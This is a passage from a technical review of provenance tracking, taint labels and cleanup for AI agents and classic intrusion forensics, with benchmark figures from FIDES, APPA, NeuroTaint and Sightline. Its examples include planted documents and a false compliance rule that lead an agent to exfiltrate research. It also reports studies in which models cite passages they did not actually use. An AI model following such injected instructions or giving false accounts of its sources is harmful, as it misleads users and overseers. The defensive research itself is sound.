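Bosman and colleagues consider trackers with the usual tenfold slowdown unsuitable for most systems in daily use. Investigators of a break-in therefore often have to work from the operating system's logs, which record coarser events, such as a program opening a file, writing another or sending data over the network. Linking these events produces a dependency graph, which they can follow backward from a suspicious file to its origin or forward from the intrusion to everything it may have touched.

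*Program-object Level Data Flow Analysis with Applications* illustrates the weakness of such graphs with the example of a web server that opens a confidential file and later sends data to the internet. The log records both events but not whether the data came from that file. If the investigator assumes that it did, the graph fills with false links, a problem known as dependence (or dependency) explosion.

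The growth is easy to calculate. Suppose a server runs all day and handles 10,000 requests, reading one input and sending one output for each. If every output might depend on every input so far, the first output has one link, the second has two and so on, which adds up to

1 + 2 + … + 10,000 = 50,005,000 links.

If each output really depends only on its own request, 10,000 of these links are correct. A malicious first request would make every output that day suspect. An AI agent's running context has the same structure.

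BEEP, which Lee, Zhang and Xu presented in 2013, splits a program's execution into smaller pieces. Most servers repeat one main loop and handle one request per iteration. BEEP finds such loops in the compiled program and logs the start and end of each iteration, so that investigators can treat each one separately. The server above would then have 10,000 short histories instead of one long one.

Units can depend on one another. One round may put a task in a queue and another may carry it out, so BEEP also looks for instructions that pass data between rounds through memory and logs them. It slowed programs by less than 2%, far less than byte-level tracking does, and in the attacks that Lee and colleagues studied it produced graphs without the explosion. But BEEP must find the loops and memory links by observing the program in advance. If two rounds exchange data in a way it did not observe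 then, the graph will lack a real link.

Later work keeps the doubtful links but gives them different weights. DepImpact, by Fang, Gao and colleagues (2022), starts from a suspicious event and scores each link leading to it, using clues such as how much data moved and how close in time the events were. It then passes the scores backward, so that an earlier object gets

score(earlier object) = sum of (weight of link × score of later object).

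DepImpact traces backward from a suspicious file and ranks the possible entry points. Suppose the file has a score of 1, and the program that wrote it had read a downloaded archive of about the same size a second earlier and a settings file that morning. If the links through the program have weights of 0.9 for the archive and 0.1 for the settings file, the archive ranks higher and is the better lead. DepImpact then traces forward from the top few entry points and keeps only the part of the graph that both searches reach.

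In tests on recorded attacks, this reduced graphs of around a million links to a few hundred. The reduction is so large because the method aims to show an investigator the main path of an attack. A cleanup has to find everything the attack changed, so low-weight links can matter. An attacker who moves a small amount of data and waits a week before using it would leave links that look unimportant by both size and timing. The few hundred remaining links are a good place to start reading, but their number doesn't show how many outputs outside them are safe to keep.

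### Undoing damage in a database

Once investigators know what an intruder did, they have to decide which later work to undo. Restoring a backup from before the attack removes all the damage, but also all the legitimate work done since. In *Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (2002), Ammann, Jajodia and Liu worked out how to undo less in a database, where work is divided into transactions that each read some values and write others.

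Suppose an attacker breaks into a warehouse's database, and four transactions follow one another:

| Transaction | Reads | Writes | Undo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker changes the stock of brake pads from 50 to 500 | | Brake-pad stock | Yes |
| 2. The system cancels an order for more brake pads | Brake-pad stock | Order list | Yes |
| 3. A clerk records a delivery of tires | Tire stock | Tire stock | No |
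| 4. A planner books a truck for the listed orders | Order list | Truck schedule | Yes |

A transaction is affected if it read a value last written by the attacker or by another affected transaction. The second transaction read the false stock figure, and the fourth read the order list that the second had changed. Undoing these two and the attacker's own transaction restores the last good values and leaves the tire delivery alone. If an employee had meanwhile counted the brake pads and entered the true number without using the old one, the new figure would be sound, and anything based on it could stay.

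The method requires a record of what each transaction read, but ordinary database logs mainly record what it wrote. Ammann and colleagues showed that analyzing the transaction programs in advance can supply much of the missing information. They also developed versions that let people keep using the database during the repair, since shutting it down may cost a business more than the damage does.

Tracing reads in this way can still undo good work. The planner in the fourth transaction might have booked the same truck even with the brake-pad order on the list. In that case, the attack would not have changed the booking, even though the booking depended on the list.

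### Running the affected steps again

Retro, which Kim, Wang and colleagues presented in 2010, uses re-execution to repair a Linux computer after an attack. During normal use, it records in detail what programs read, wrote and ran. To make the repair, it rolls back the attacker's action and reruns the legitimate actions that used the affected data. If an action now receives the same input as it did originally, or produces the same output, the repair doesn't need to go further along that path.

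Suppose an attacker adds an account called Eve to the file that lists a computer's users, and Alice later logs in. The login program read a file that the attacker had changed, so a tracker that follows files would mark Alice's whole session as suspect. Retro can record more precisely that the program looked up Alice's entry. That entry is the same with or without Eve's account, so Alice keeps her work. Applying this level of detail to the bus report would mean recording which claim in summary A a later step used, instead of only that the step had read summary A.

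Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks, some real and some constructed, including six from earlier research. It often repaired the computer without help from the user, though some repairs needed a person to settle a conflict. It also avoided cases where earlier tools had undone legitimate changes or left the attacker's changes in place. Keeping the records made tasks take from about a third longer to more than twice as long, depending on the workload, and produced between 4 and 150 gigabytes of logs a day.

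Effects outside the computer are harder to repair. Retro can't recall an email that a program has already sent, so it relies on compensating actions, such as telling the user how the output would have differed. Most ordinary programs, unlike AI agents, do the same thing again when given the same input, so Retro can stop when a rerun produces an unchanged result.

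## Experiments on taint tracking through language models

A tracker can't follow data through a language model step by step as it can through an ordinary program, so the safest rule is to treat everything a model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted too. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) adopts this rule because nobody can determine in general whether a text influenced what the model did next. Zha and Wang add that only something outside the model can remove the untrusted label, such as a fixed validation program, a signature check or a person's approval.

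The model can't establish that its own work is untainted, because its judgment would be another output written after reading the same text. If the agent came to believe the battery test was real by reading document 7, its assurance that summary A is sound adds no evidence.

### How the marks take over a session

Suppose the city's agent works for 100 steps, and each step has a 5% chance of reading an untrusted page. The output of step *n* is clean only if none of the first *n* steps read one, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. This probability falls below one half at step 14. On average, about 81 of the 100 outputs are marked, although only five steps read anything untrusted. If the agent saves a marked note and opens it the next week, later outputs in that session are marked too.

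Listing the sources by name in each label doesn't solve the problem. If the model's context carries over from one document to the next, note 8 gets the label {1, …, 8} and the report's label lists all 20 documents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, because every item ends up labeled "everything". The number of outputs marked when a document is withdrawn then depends on when the model read that document. In the bus example, withdrawing document 1 would mark all 24 derived outputs, and withdrawing document 20 would mark five.

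Dividing the work among several agents slows the spread of labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated tasks of up to 20 tool calls without using a language model. An agent that received labeled text took on the label permanently. Fewer calls ended up labeled when there were more agents, when agents could message each other directly and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. With four sensitive calls out of 20, the share of labeled calls was about five percentage points higher when messages went through a central coordinator than when agents messaged each other directly. But direct links give administrators more connections to monitor, and labels kept spreading even in the best layout. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

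### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that keeps the main model from reading untrusted text it doesn't need to read. When a tool returns such text, FIDES stores it under a variable name and shows the model only the name. The model can then forward three emails to a colleague without reading them. If the task calls for a summary, a second model with no access to tools writes it, and FIDES stores the summary under another name.

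Sometimes the main model needs information from the emails, such as whether anyone has asked for a meeting, before it can choose its next action. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no or picking from a fixed list. The label records this restriction, so a policy can accept the answer because one word is unlikely to carry a hidden instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings. Their policies blocked many actions, such as bank transfers, once untrusted text had entered the main model's context. With GPT-4o and no attacks under way, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

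| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 64% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 50% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 65% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 64% | 48% |

The second column shows the loss in performance under the conservative rule, which was large everywhere except in travel, where the policy allowed many tools to run after an untrusted read. FIDES recovered part of the loss, but GPT-4o often confused the variable names, so hiding text reduced performance even without checks. When Costa and colleagues added attacks, 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks, and none succeeded against any agent with checks.

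FIDES tracks data that passes from one step to another, but not every influence on the agent's choice of steps. Costa and colleagues decided against tracking those influences because it would rule out too many tool calls. *SPA* (2026) tracks them by having every step inside a branch or loop inherit the label of the condition that led there. It also stores labels with saved items, so they persist across user requests.

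### Dropping labels that made no difference

An earlier approach is to work out which inputs the answer needed. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, proposed this procedure:

1. The model answers using all the documents.
2. The system removes the untrusted documents and measures how much less likely the model now finds the same answer.
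3. If the difference is small, the model writes a new answer from the trusted documents alone.
4. The user receives the new answer, labeled as trusted.

Step 2 uses perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text a low probability for its length. If the model gives the *n* words or word pieces of the answer probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁p₂…pₙ)^(−1/n). The answer qualifies if removing the untrusted documents raises its perplexity by no more than a chosen tolerance.

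In a test on pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles, a small Llama 2 model upgraded 57% of the answers that didn't need the unreliable article, but 23% of its upgrades dropped an article that the answer did need. A larger Llama 2 model upgraded 39%, and 19% of its upgrades dropped a needed article. These mistakes can make the final answer worse, but they can't let untrusted text into it, because the model writes that answer without seeing the text. Someone who skipped step 3 and only relabeled the old answers would leave some corrupted outputs in use.

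Siddiqui and colleagues also asked the models which documents had mattered. On questions with 14 documents each, the removal method found exactly the right combinations 86% of the time, while the larger model's own account was right 13% of the time. Both models date from 2023, and the larger did much better than the smaller, so current models may give better accounts.

### Reading in a disposable branch

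*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conservative rule but gives an agent ways to continue after a block. For example, the agent can read the untrusted page in a copy of the conversation and return only values in a form fixed beforehand, such as a whole number between 1 and 30. The system then discards the copy. The main conversation never contained the page, so it can keep its label.

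APPA also allows partial labels. If nobody has classified a tool, the label lists that tool's output as an unknown source, separately from what the system has already established. The agent can continue until it attempts an action that depends on the missing information. That action stays blocked until an approved procedure classifies the source. When APPA blocks an action, it lists possible remedies, such as completing a missing step or getting one-time approval for that exact action.

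Most of the completed work depended on these remedies. On a set of 20 simulated office tasks, each repeated several times, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its attempts. It completed 35% without the list of remedies and 57% without branches. No attack succeeded against any of the three versions. APPA did worse on a benchmark's memory tasks, completing 71 of 150 attempts, while a simple FIDES setup completed all 150. But that setup didn't check what passed from memory to the user, and it let through 103 of 150 attacks when the prompts encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found.

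A value in the right form can still be false, as Kravchenko and colleagues point out. Suppose a branch reads document 7 and returns the number 12 for the battery's life in years. If the city's policy treats any valid number as trusted, every budget that uses the 12 will be unmarked, even though the number rests on the fabricated test. The yes-or-no answers in FIDES carry the same risk. Both designs mainly guard against hidden instructions and leaks, so a city that is also concerned about false facts would need a separate record linking the 12 to document 7.

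### How NeuroTaint audits a log

These systems label text while the agent works, but Cai and colleagues' NeuroTaint examines the log after a run, which is closer to the city's position. The user first lists the tools that bring in outside text (sources), such as web search, and the tools that can do damage (sinks), such as those that send emails or write reports.

NeuroTaint builds a provenance graph with a node for each tool call. Each arrow carries a label with the original source, the kind of evidence for the link and a confidence score. For every sink call, NeuroTaint follows the graph back to the sources that could have reached it. It then compares each source with the content of the call in up to four ways, starting with the cheapest:

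- **Marker:** During the run, NeuroTaint adds a random code to the source text. If the code appears in the sink call, the agent copied it.
- **Wording:** It finds the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
- **Meaning:** A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. NeuroTaint calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. A match normally requires 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
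- **Passages:** It repeats the comparison a few sentences at a time, because one relevant paragraph can get lost in a long page.

Comparing meaning could link "a long service life" in summary A to "twelve years" in document 7. None of the four can detect a source that changed what the agent did without leaving content behind, as in the earlier scenario where a false compliance rule made the agent send its research to an outside address.

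For such cases, NeuroTaint uses a judge model to predict whether the call would still have happened without the source. The judge receives the original history and a copy in which neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", replaces the source. If the judge predicts that the call would not have happened, NeuroTaint reports an influence. Nobody reruns the agent to check the prediction, and the confidence score is the judge's own estimate. NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time. If two planted pages contained the same false rule, the judge could correctly predict each time that the call would have happened anyway, and NeuroTaint would miss both.

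Labels also have to last between sessions. In one test scenario, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast and uses it in a report three days later. NeuroTaint saves the labels with the forecast, restores them when the agent retrieves it, and then checks whether the agent used the forecast in the report.

### Testing the comparison with FIDES

Cai and colleagues created TaintBench to evaluate NeuroTaint. The benchmark contains 400 scenarios in 20 open-source agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content is supposed to reach or influence a sink. An agent using GPT-4.1-mini ran each scenario five times, and the majority outcome counted as the result.

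NeuroTaint flagged 203 scenarios, 187 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, was 187/203 = 0.921. Its recall, the share of real flows that the system flags, was 187/200 = 0.935. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only when both precision and recall are high. NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928. FIDES had a precision of 0.505, a recall of 0.540 and an F1 score of 0.522.

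| Scenario type | Scenarios | NeuroTaint flags | FIDES flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow with copied wording | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Flow through repeated paraphrase | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence only on the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other flows | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| No flow, ordinary case | 180 | 1 | 94 |
| No flow, but source and output share a topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |
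| No flow, and the model could know the content already | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The gap of 0.406 in F1 overstates NeuroTaint's advantage over FIDES. A tool that flagged all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.667, well above the FIDES score. FIDES blocks actions as an agent runs, but Cai and colleagues used it as an auditor that mostly looks for a path from a source tool to a sink tool. It flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Leaving those frameworks out raises its F1 score to about 0.58. On two existing benchmarks that score unsafe actions, NeuroTaint and FIDES performed almost identically.

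The benchmark also favors NeuroTaint because the same team designed both, and the types of flow correspond closely to NeuroTaint's detection methods. Two of the authors reviewed every scenario, and the team fixed the labels before comparing the systems. But the team also raised the threshold for similar meaning from 0.60 to 0.95 for what it calls "safe-control policies". If these policies applied to the scenarios without a flow, NeuroTaint needed a closer match to report a flow in the scenarios where it could raise a false alarm, and its precision would be lower in a real audit.

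NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios with a shared topic, and these scenarios matter most for the city. Documents 3 and 7 both discuss how fast the battery charges, so a sentence based only on document 3 would also resemble document 7. An audit based on similarity could therefore flag much of a sound report. Fourteen cases are few, but research reports usually draw on many documents about one subject.

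Real logs will also contain a smaller share of corrupted outputs than TaintBench does. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged 8% of the scenarios without a flow. If 50 of 1,000 outputs derived from a bad document, a system with the same rates would catch about 47 of them and wrongly flag 76 others, so more than 60% of its flags would be wrong.

Recall is harder to interpret with stronger models. With Claude Opus 4.6 running the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, partly because the model often stopped before reaching the sink. TaintBench labels each scenario by what it was meant to produce, so a flow that never happened can still count as a miss.

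A detected flow doesn't prove that the output is false or harmful. Cai and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review the 203 flagged scenarios and decide whether each action was unsafe. The model dismissed all 16 false alarms, along with eight of the 187 real flows. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a similar two-stage check for private data. A conservative tracker lists the records that a message might reveal, and a separate model compares the message with them.

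### Tracing an answer to the passages behind it

A cleanup would be much smaller if the city could tell which retrieved passages an answer had used. One method applies the removal test already described to one passage at a time. Another, *GIF* (2026), estimates how strongly the output responds to small changes in the model's internal representation of a passage. Other methods use the model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text as it processes the next.

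*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on prompts that open-source programs fill in with values such as a user's question or a retrieved document. Three leading models judged whether each answer reflected each value inserted into its prompt. In 12% to 14% of cases they judged that it did not, so marking every output as derived from every input would have been right at least 86% of the time. However, these prompts had fewer than two inserted values on average, and an answer written with 20 documents in context may use a much smaller share of them.

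Their own tool, Sightline, learns from labeled examples which attention patterns indicate that the model used an input rather than just reading it. The table gives ranges across four small open models. The middle column shows the chance that a method ranks a used input above an unused one when the prompt contains two extra copies of the used input. Guessing would score 50%. For the last column, the researchers set each method to miss about 1% of used inputs.

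| Method | Correct ranking with duplicates | Unused inputs it clears |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 99–100% | 44–66% |
| AttnTrace (attention) | 71–96% | 22–27% |
| Removing one input | 54–69% | 13–19% |
| GIF, over 32 output positions | 63–74% | 1–12% |

Removal fails with duplicates because the model can get the same content from another copy. GIF has particular trouble when the model is nearly certain of its answer, since small changes to an input then have almost no effect. Sightline takes at most 0.2 seconds per call. It was about as accurate when one open model read another model's prompts and answers, so the city might be able to trace a report even if it can't inspect the model that wrote it.

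Removing document 7 is a poor test of whether the agent used it for the charging time, because document 3 also gives that time. In a cleanup, removal can still be useful because it is a better test of whether the claim can stay without document 7, provided document 3 is independent.

Sightline's 1% miss rate is an average over programs like those used to set it, and a document written to deceive may not resemble them. The risk of a miss also grows when each output feeds the next. If misses are independent, the chance of losing a real trail is about 3% over the three calls from document 7 to the report, and about 18% over 20 calls.

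## Provenance records in agent pipelines: what they hold and how often they are right

Sightline and NeuroTaint look for a source's influence after an agent has written something. A pipeline can also record each output's sources as it runs, so the city could look up document 7 and list everything made from it. A standard format for such records has existed since 2013. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how often AI agents' records are right, and accuracy depends heavily on how each entry was created.

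### The W3C PROV model

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) is a general vocabulary for provenance from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. It has three basic categories:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as document 7 or summary A.
- An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. Writing note 7 is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. People, organizations and running software all qualify, so the city is an agent in this sense as well as its AI system.

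Named relations connect them:

| Relation | In the bus example |
|---|---|
| used | The writing of note 7 used document 7 |
| wasGeneratedBy | Note 7 came out of that writing step |
| wasDerivedFrom | Note 7 derives from document 7 |
| wasAssociatedWith | The AI agent carried out the writing step |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The AI agent worked for the city |
| wasInvalidatedBy | A cleanup removed note 7 |

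If the agent rewrites summary A, the new text is a new entity, which the record can link to the old one as a revision. A cleanup can then withdraw the old version and keep the new one. W3C also lets a set of provenance statements count as an entity with its own provenance, so a reader can see whether logging software or the AI agent wrote them.

An activity can use one thing and produce another without the second being derived from the first. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it. The painting activity used that paint and produced the picture, but most people would not call the picture a derivation of the paint. The standard does not specify how to establish that a derivation exists. For the city, a log showing that the agent read document 7 before writing summary A justifies the "used" relation, but someone still has to find out whether "wasDerivedFrom"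 also holds.

Summary A may derive from note 7, and note 7 from document 7, without anything from document 7 reaching summary A, for example if the agent used only a remark that it had added to the note itself. Moreau (2013), one of the standard's two editors, told colleagues that the working group had no consensus on whether derivation carries through a chain. A program that follows the arrows forward from a corrupted source treats every output it reaches as derived from that source.

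### Following a fault through PROV-AGENT

The 2013 standard has no specific terms for prompts or language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, each tool run and model call as an activity, and prompts and responses as entities. The record of a model call also includes the model's name, provider and settings. To collect these records, a developer adds a short tag to each tool's code and sends model calls through a wrapper that logs them.

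One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. For each layer of the part, sensors collect data on the print, a physics model predicts the results of several possible settings, and another program scores them. An AI agent using GPT-4o then chooses a setting. The agent also uses that choice as an input when it chooses the setting for the next layer, so one mistake can affect the rest of the print.

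Suppose an engineer notices a strange choice for layer 2. The backward query retraces how it came about:

1. It goes from the choice to the tool run that produced it.
2. From there it finds the prompt, the model's response, the scores for layer 2 and the choice made for layer 1.
3. It follows the scores back through the scoring program and the physics model to the sensor readings.
4. It ends at the setup that the scientist entered before printing began.

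The engineer can check each item along the way. If the readings were already wrong, the sensor is at fault. If the readings and scores were sound but the response misstated them, the model made the mistake.

The forward query starts from the bad choice and finds the tool run for layer 3, which used it. It then finds the choice for layer 3, the tool run for layer 4, and so on to the last layer. In a print of 1,000 layers, it would return the choices for all 998 later layers. The agent might have made most of those choices anyway, so they are only candidates for checking.

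Souza and colleagues demonstrated these queries on a workflow that imitated the printer's, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They did not measure how often the answers were right. Links recorded by logging software should reliably show which data went into each step, but not which data GPT-4o relied on.

Detailed records also grow large. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that dozens of calls and thousands of retrieved documents produce a graph that is hard to query quickly. It raises the option of keeping full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. But the risk of an output can change later. The city might keep only a summary record for a routine note on charging times, then base a purchase on that note.

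### Rebuilding the graph from plain logs

Many agents run without this logging and leave only a chronological list of messages and tool calls. *GRADE* (2026) notes that such a trace shows who acted and when, but never what a step relied on. A few links are visible, as when the agent edits a named file, but an investigator has to make assumptions about the rest. The most cautious assumption, that every step used all the earlier ones, leads to the dependence explosion described earlier.

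*AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries to recover a smaller graph. The program first links two tool calls if the earlier one returns an identifier, such as a file name or web address, and the later one contains exactly the same identifier. It then lists weaker matches, such as a shared value or search term, as candidates. Finally, a language model reviews the draft and proposes changes, and the program accepts only those that refer to real items and fit the order of events. The graph keeps exact matches, candidates and the model's changes distinguishable, so the city could rely on the exact matches and have someone check the others.

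Nobody knows yet how accurate these graphs are. Wu and colleagues found no benchmark with known correct links, so they began making one by hand-marking 234 links in 10 traces. They call the early results promising but give no figures. Their published examples show that the graphs can help a person understand a run, but finding every output to withdraw is a higher standard.

*SearchAtlas* (2026) rebuilds graphs from the logs of search agents and compares them with graphs that people checked by hand. The F1 score ranged from 0.814 to 0.860 across the four models that did the linking. If precision and recall were both 0.84, 16 of every 100 links in the graph would be false, and 16 of every 100 real links would be missing. The path from document 7 to the bus report has three links, so if errors were independent, the graph would contain the whole path in only about 59% of cases (0.84³).

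Wang, Yu and colleagues, whose memory repair method depends on provenance graphs, note that missing links leave contamination undetected and false links lead to needless withdrawals. They therefore require the agent's software to log the links rather than infer them from ordinary text logs.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey why accuracy is hard even to define. People may reasonably disagree over whether a passage counts as a dependency if the agent had it but didn't need it, so one run can have several defensible graphs. The researchers suggest scoring each link separately and giving less weight to links on which the annotators disagreed. They also advise against combining logged and inferred links in a single accuracy figure, because anyone can check a logged link against the log, while an inferred one is a judgment.

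More detailed logging would not settle that judgment, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend spending the money instead on the ability to rerun steps with an input changed or removed. They also found few reports of logs being protected against later changes, which matters if whoever planted document 7 could also edit the logs.

### When the model names its own sources

The easiest way to record which sources an answer depends on is to have the model cite them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider such self-reports the weakest type of provenance. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested them in *Cited but Unused*. They gave a model five retrieved passages and asked it a question. They then found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. The model had used the passages if it now gave the false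 value, and had answered from memory if it repeated the original.

| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers that carried a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The citations in the last column could not be right, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage. Yet the four larger models cited a passage about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the text.

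Abbas and colleagues checked these citations with a model trained to judge whether one text supports another, but it separated the two groups of answers no better than chance. With Qwen2.5-7B, it gave the memory answers a higher average support score than the others (0.33 against 0.21). Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with what it has written. That can't be the whole explanation here, because every cited passage gave a different date from the answer. The checker must also have missed the contradiction.

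These percentages depend on how the researchers changed the dates. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share answered from memory was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Models may fall back on memory when a passage looks implausible. In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave both the passage's date and the one it remembered, and disputed the source. All six models are small by current standards, so the experiment is stronger evidence that citations can misstate an answer's origin than of how often this happens in leading systems.

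Citations can mislead even when the model did use the supplied material. *OmniTrace* (2026) had Qwen2.5-Omni cite its evidence after each sentence, then hid the cited parts of the documents and measured the effect on the answer. Hiding the same number of parts chosen by an outside tracing method had 1.7 times the effect. The pattern varied, and for one other model, hiding the cited parts of videos had the larger effect. Asking for citations also changed the answers, and accuracy on video questions fell from 72.3% to 55.3%.

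*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) suggests a reason. It examines a model's internal workings and concludes that the decision to cite relies heavily on shortcuts, such as matching names in the passage and the answer. Documents 3 and 7 name the same battery, so a model using such shortcuts might cite either one for the charging time, regardless of which one it had used.

### Records that make a prediction

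A support label is easier to test than an ordinary citation because it predicts whether an output will survive if a source is removed. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary had a model write such a label, called a receipt, each time it added something to a knowledge graph. Choudhary then removed evidence and compared the labels' predictions with what the model did.

The main graph came from 300 abstracts of cancer papers, 61 of which journals had retracted. Claude Sonnet did the model's part of the work in August 2026. The graph had four layers:

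| Layer | Items | How the system made them |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 2,784 | The model extracted them from the abstracts |
| Merges | 165 | The model judged that two names meant the same thing |
| Inferred links | 21,373 | Fixed rules derived them from the claims and merges |
| Summaries | 59 | The model described groups of related items |

Choudhary tested two withdrawals. One removed every statement from the 61 retracted papers. The other removed every statement that used one type of relation, as a maintainer might do after deciding that the system extracted that relation badly.

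Existing systems usually delete a claim only when all its sources are gone. Choudhary tested this cleanup by running 300 keyword searches on medical subject terms and checking the top ten results of each. A search counted as contaminated if the results included anything the model would no longer produce from the remaining evidence. Deleting the directly extracted claims reduced the share of contaminated searches from 32.2% to 28.0% after the retractions, but the share stayed at 36.8% after the other withdrawal. Most of the damage was in the inferred links and summaries, which this cleanup doesn't remove.

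### The re-derivation audit

To find out which items should survive, Choudhary audited each merge and summary whose label mentioned withdrawn evidence. Each audit involved showing the model its earlier conclusion and the remaining evidence, then asking whether it would still reach that conclusion. An item counted as live if at least four of five attempts reproduced it and as dead if at most one did. The inferred links didn't need an audit because a program could reapply the fixed rules.

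Five attempts are enough to classify an item only roughly. If the model would reproduce an item half the time, the audit has a 62% chance of leaving it undecided, a 19% chance of classifying it as live and a 19% chance of classifying it as dead. If the model would reproduce it 80% of the time, the audit classifies it as live in 74% of cases and almost never as dead.

Converted from percentages into numbers of items, the results were:

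| Withdrawal | Layer | Items with a verdict | Label was right | Label kept a dead item | Label discarded a live item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers | Merges | 19 | 13 (68%) | 4 | 2 |
| Retracted papers | Summaries | 6 | 2 (33%) | 4 | 0 |
| One type of relation | Merges | 26 | 22 (85%) | 3 | 1 |
| One type of relation | Summaries | 22 | 8 (36%) | 14 | 0 |

One merge treated MAPK and ERK, two names used in cell biology, as the same thing. It had lost some of its evidence, but its label also listed an unaffected paper, and all five attempts to reproduce the merge succeeded. The label on a summary about the gene AIM2 also listed unaffected evidence, but all five attempts to reproduce the summary failed. A cleanup that relied on the label would have wrongly kept the summary.

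All 18 wrong summary labels erred in this direction. This is the more dangerous error when bad content would do serious harm, and it is easy to miss because the item stays in the graph and looks well supported.

Some of these groups are tiny, so Choudhary also withdrew ten random sets of papers. Across these tests, labels kept dead content for 18% of merges and 41% of summaries. The summary rate ranged from 21% to 70% between withdrawals. The tests used the same graph, so many of the 109 summary verdicts are about the same summaries under different withdrawals, and they provide less information than verdicts on 109 separate summaries would.

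The contrast between merges and summaries held in other conditions. Claude Opus, a stronger model, agreed with Sonnet on more than 90% of the items both could decide. On a graph of 150 US Supreme Court opinions, merge labels were right in 80% and 76% of cases and summary labels in 44% and 13%. When Opus built the cancer graph, its summary labels kept dead content in 8% of cases after the retractions, against 67% for Sonnet's. After one type of relation was withdrawn, the figures were closer, at 50% for Opus and 64% for Sonnet. The size of the problem therefore varies considerably with the model and the material.

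### One record for each sentence

Most of the problems with summaries came from the format of the labels. The original prompt asked for the facts behind each sentence, but the system stored them in one list for the whole summary. The cleanup then treated each entry in the list as enough to support the entire summary. Suppose a summary has one sentence on battery life, based on document 7, and another on charging, based on document 3. Its list would have two entries, {7} and {3}. If document 7 were removed, the cleanup would keep both sentences because {3} remained, although document 3 supports only the sentence on charging.

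Choudhary tried two other formats. In one, the model listed only evidence that could support the entire summary. This format kept no dead summaries, but the model seldom claimed any alternative evidence, so following its labels would mean deleting nearly every summary that had lost a source. In the other, the model wrote a separate label for each sentence. These labels were right for all 61 sentences with a verdict after the retractions and for 106 of 121 (88%) after the other withdrawal.

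The improvement is real, but these percentages overstate the labels' contribution. The paper's counts imply that all 61 sentences in the retraction test were dead, so a rule that deleted every sentence with any withdrawn evidence would also have been right 100% of the time. In the other test, 103 of the 121 sentences were dead, so the same rule would have been right 85% of the time, compared with 88% for the labels. The labels correctly kept eight of the 18 live sentences, but wrongly discarded the other ten and kept five dead ones. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing which sentence used which evidence, and little from the model's claims about alternatives.

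A cleanup could still keep at least part of 33 of the 35 affected summaries by removing only the sentences that the audit found to be dead. The city could likewise remove the sentence on battery life and keep the rest of summary A.

Asking the model to label each sentence also changed how it wrote. It produced 857 sentences averaging seven words, compared with 181 averaging 16 words before, and almost two-thirds of the new sentences were based on a single statement. Sentences like these are easier to check but may leave out the comparisons between sources that make a summary useful.

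### Why rebuilding and comparing failed

Rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers is no substitute for labels. As mentioned earlier, Choudhary's two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed far more than the original differed from a build without the 61 retracted papers. The table breaks these differences down by layer, counting the items that appeared in one graph but not the other:

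| Layer | Two builds from the same abstracts | With and without the retracted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 3,294 | 506 |
| Merges | 236 | 54 |
| Inferred links | 25,826 | 5,647 |
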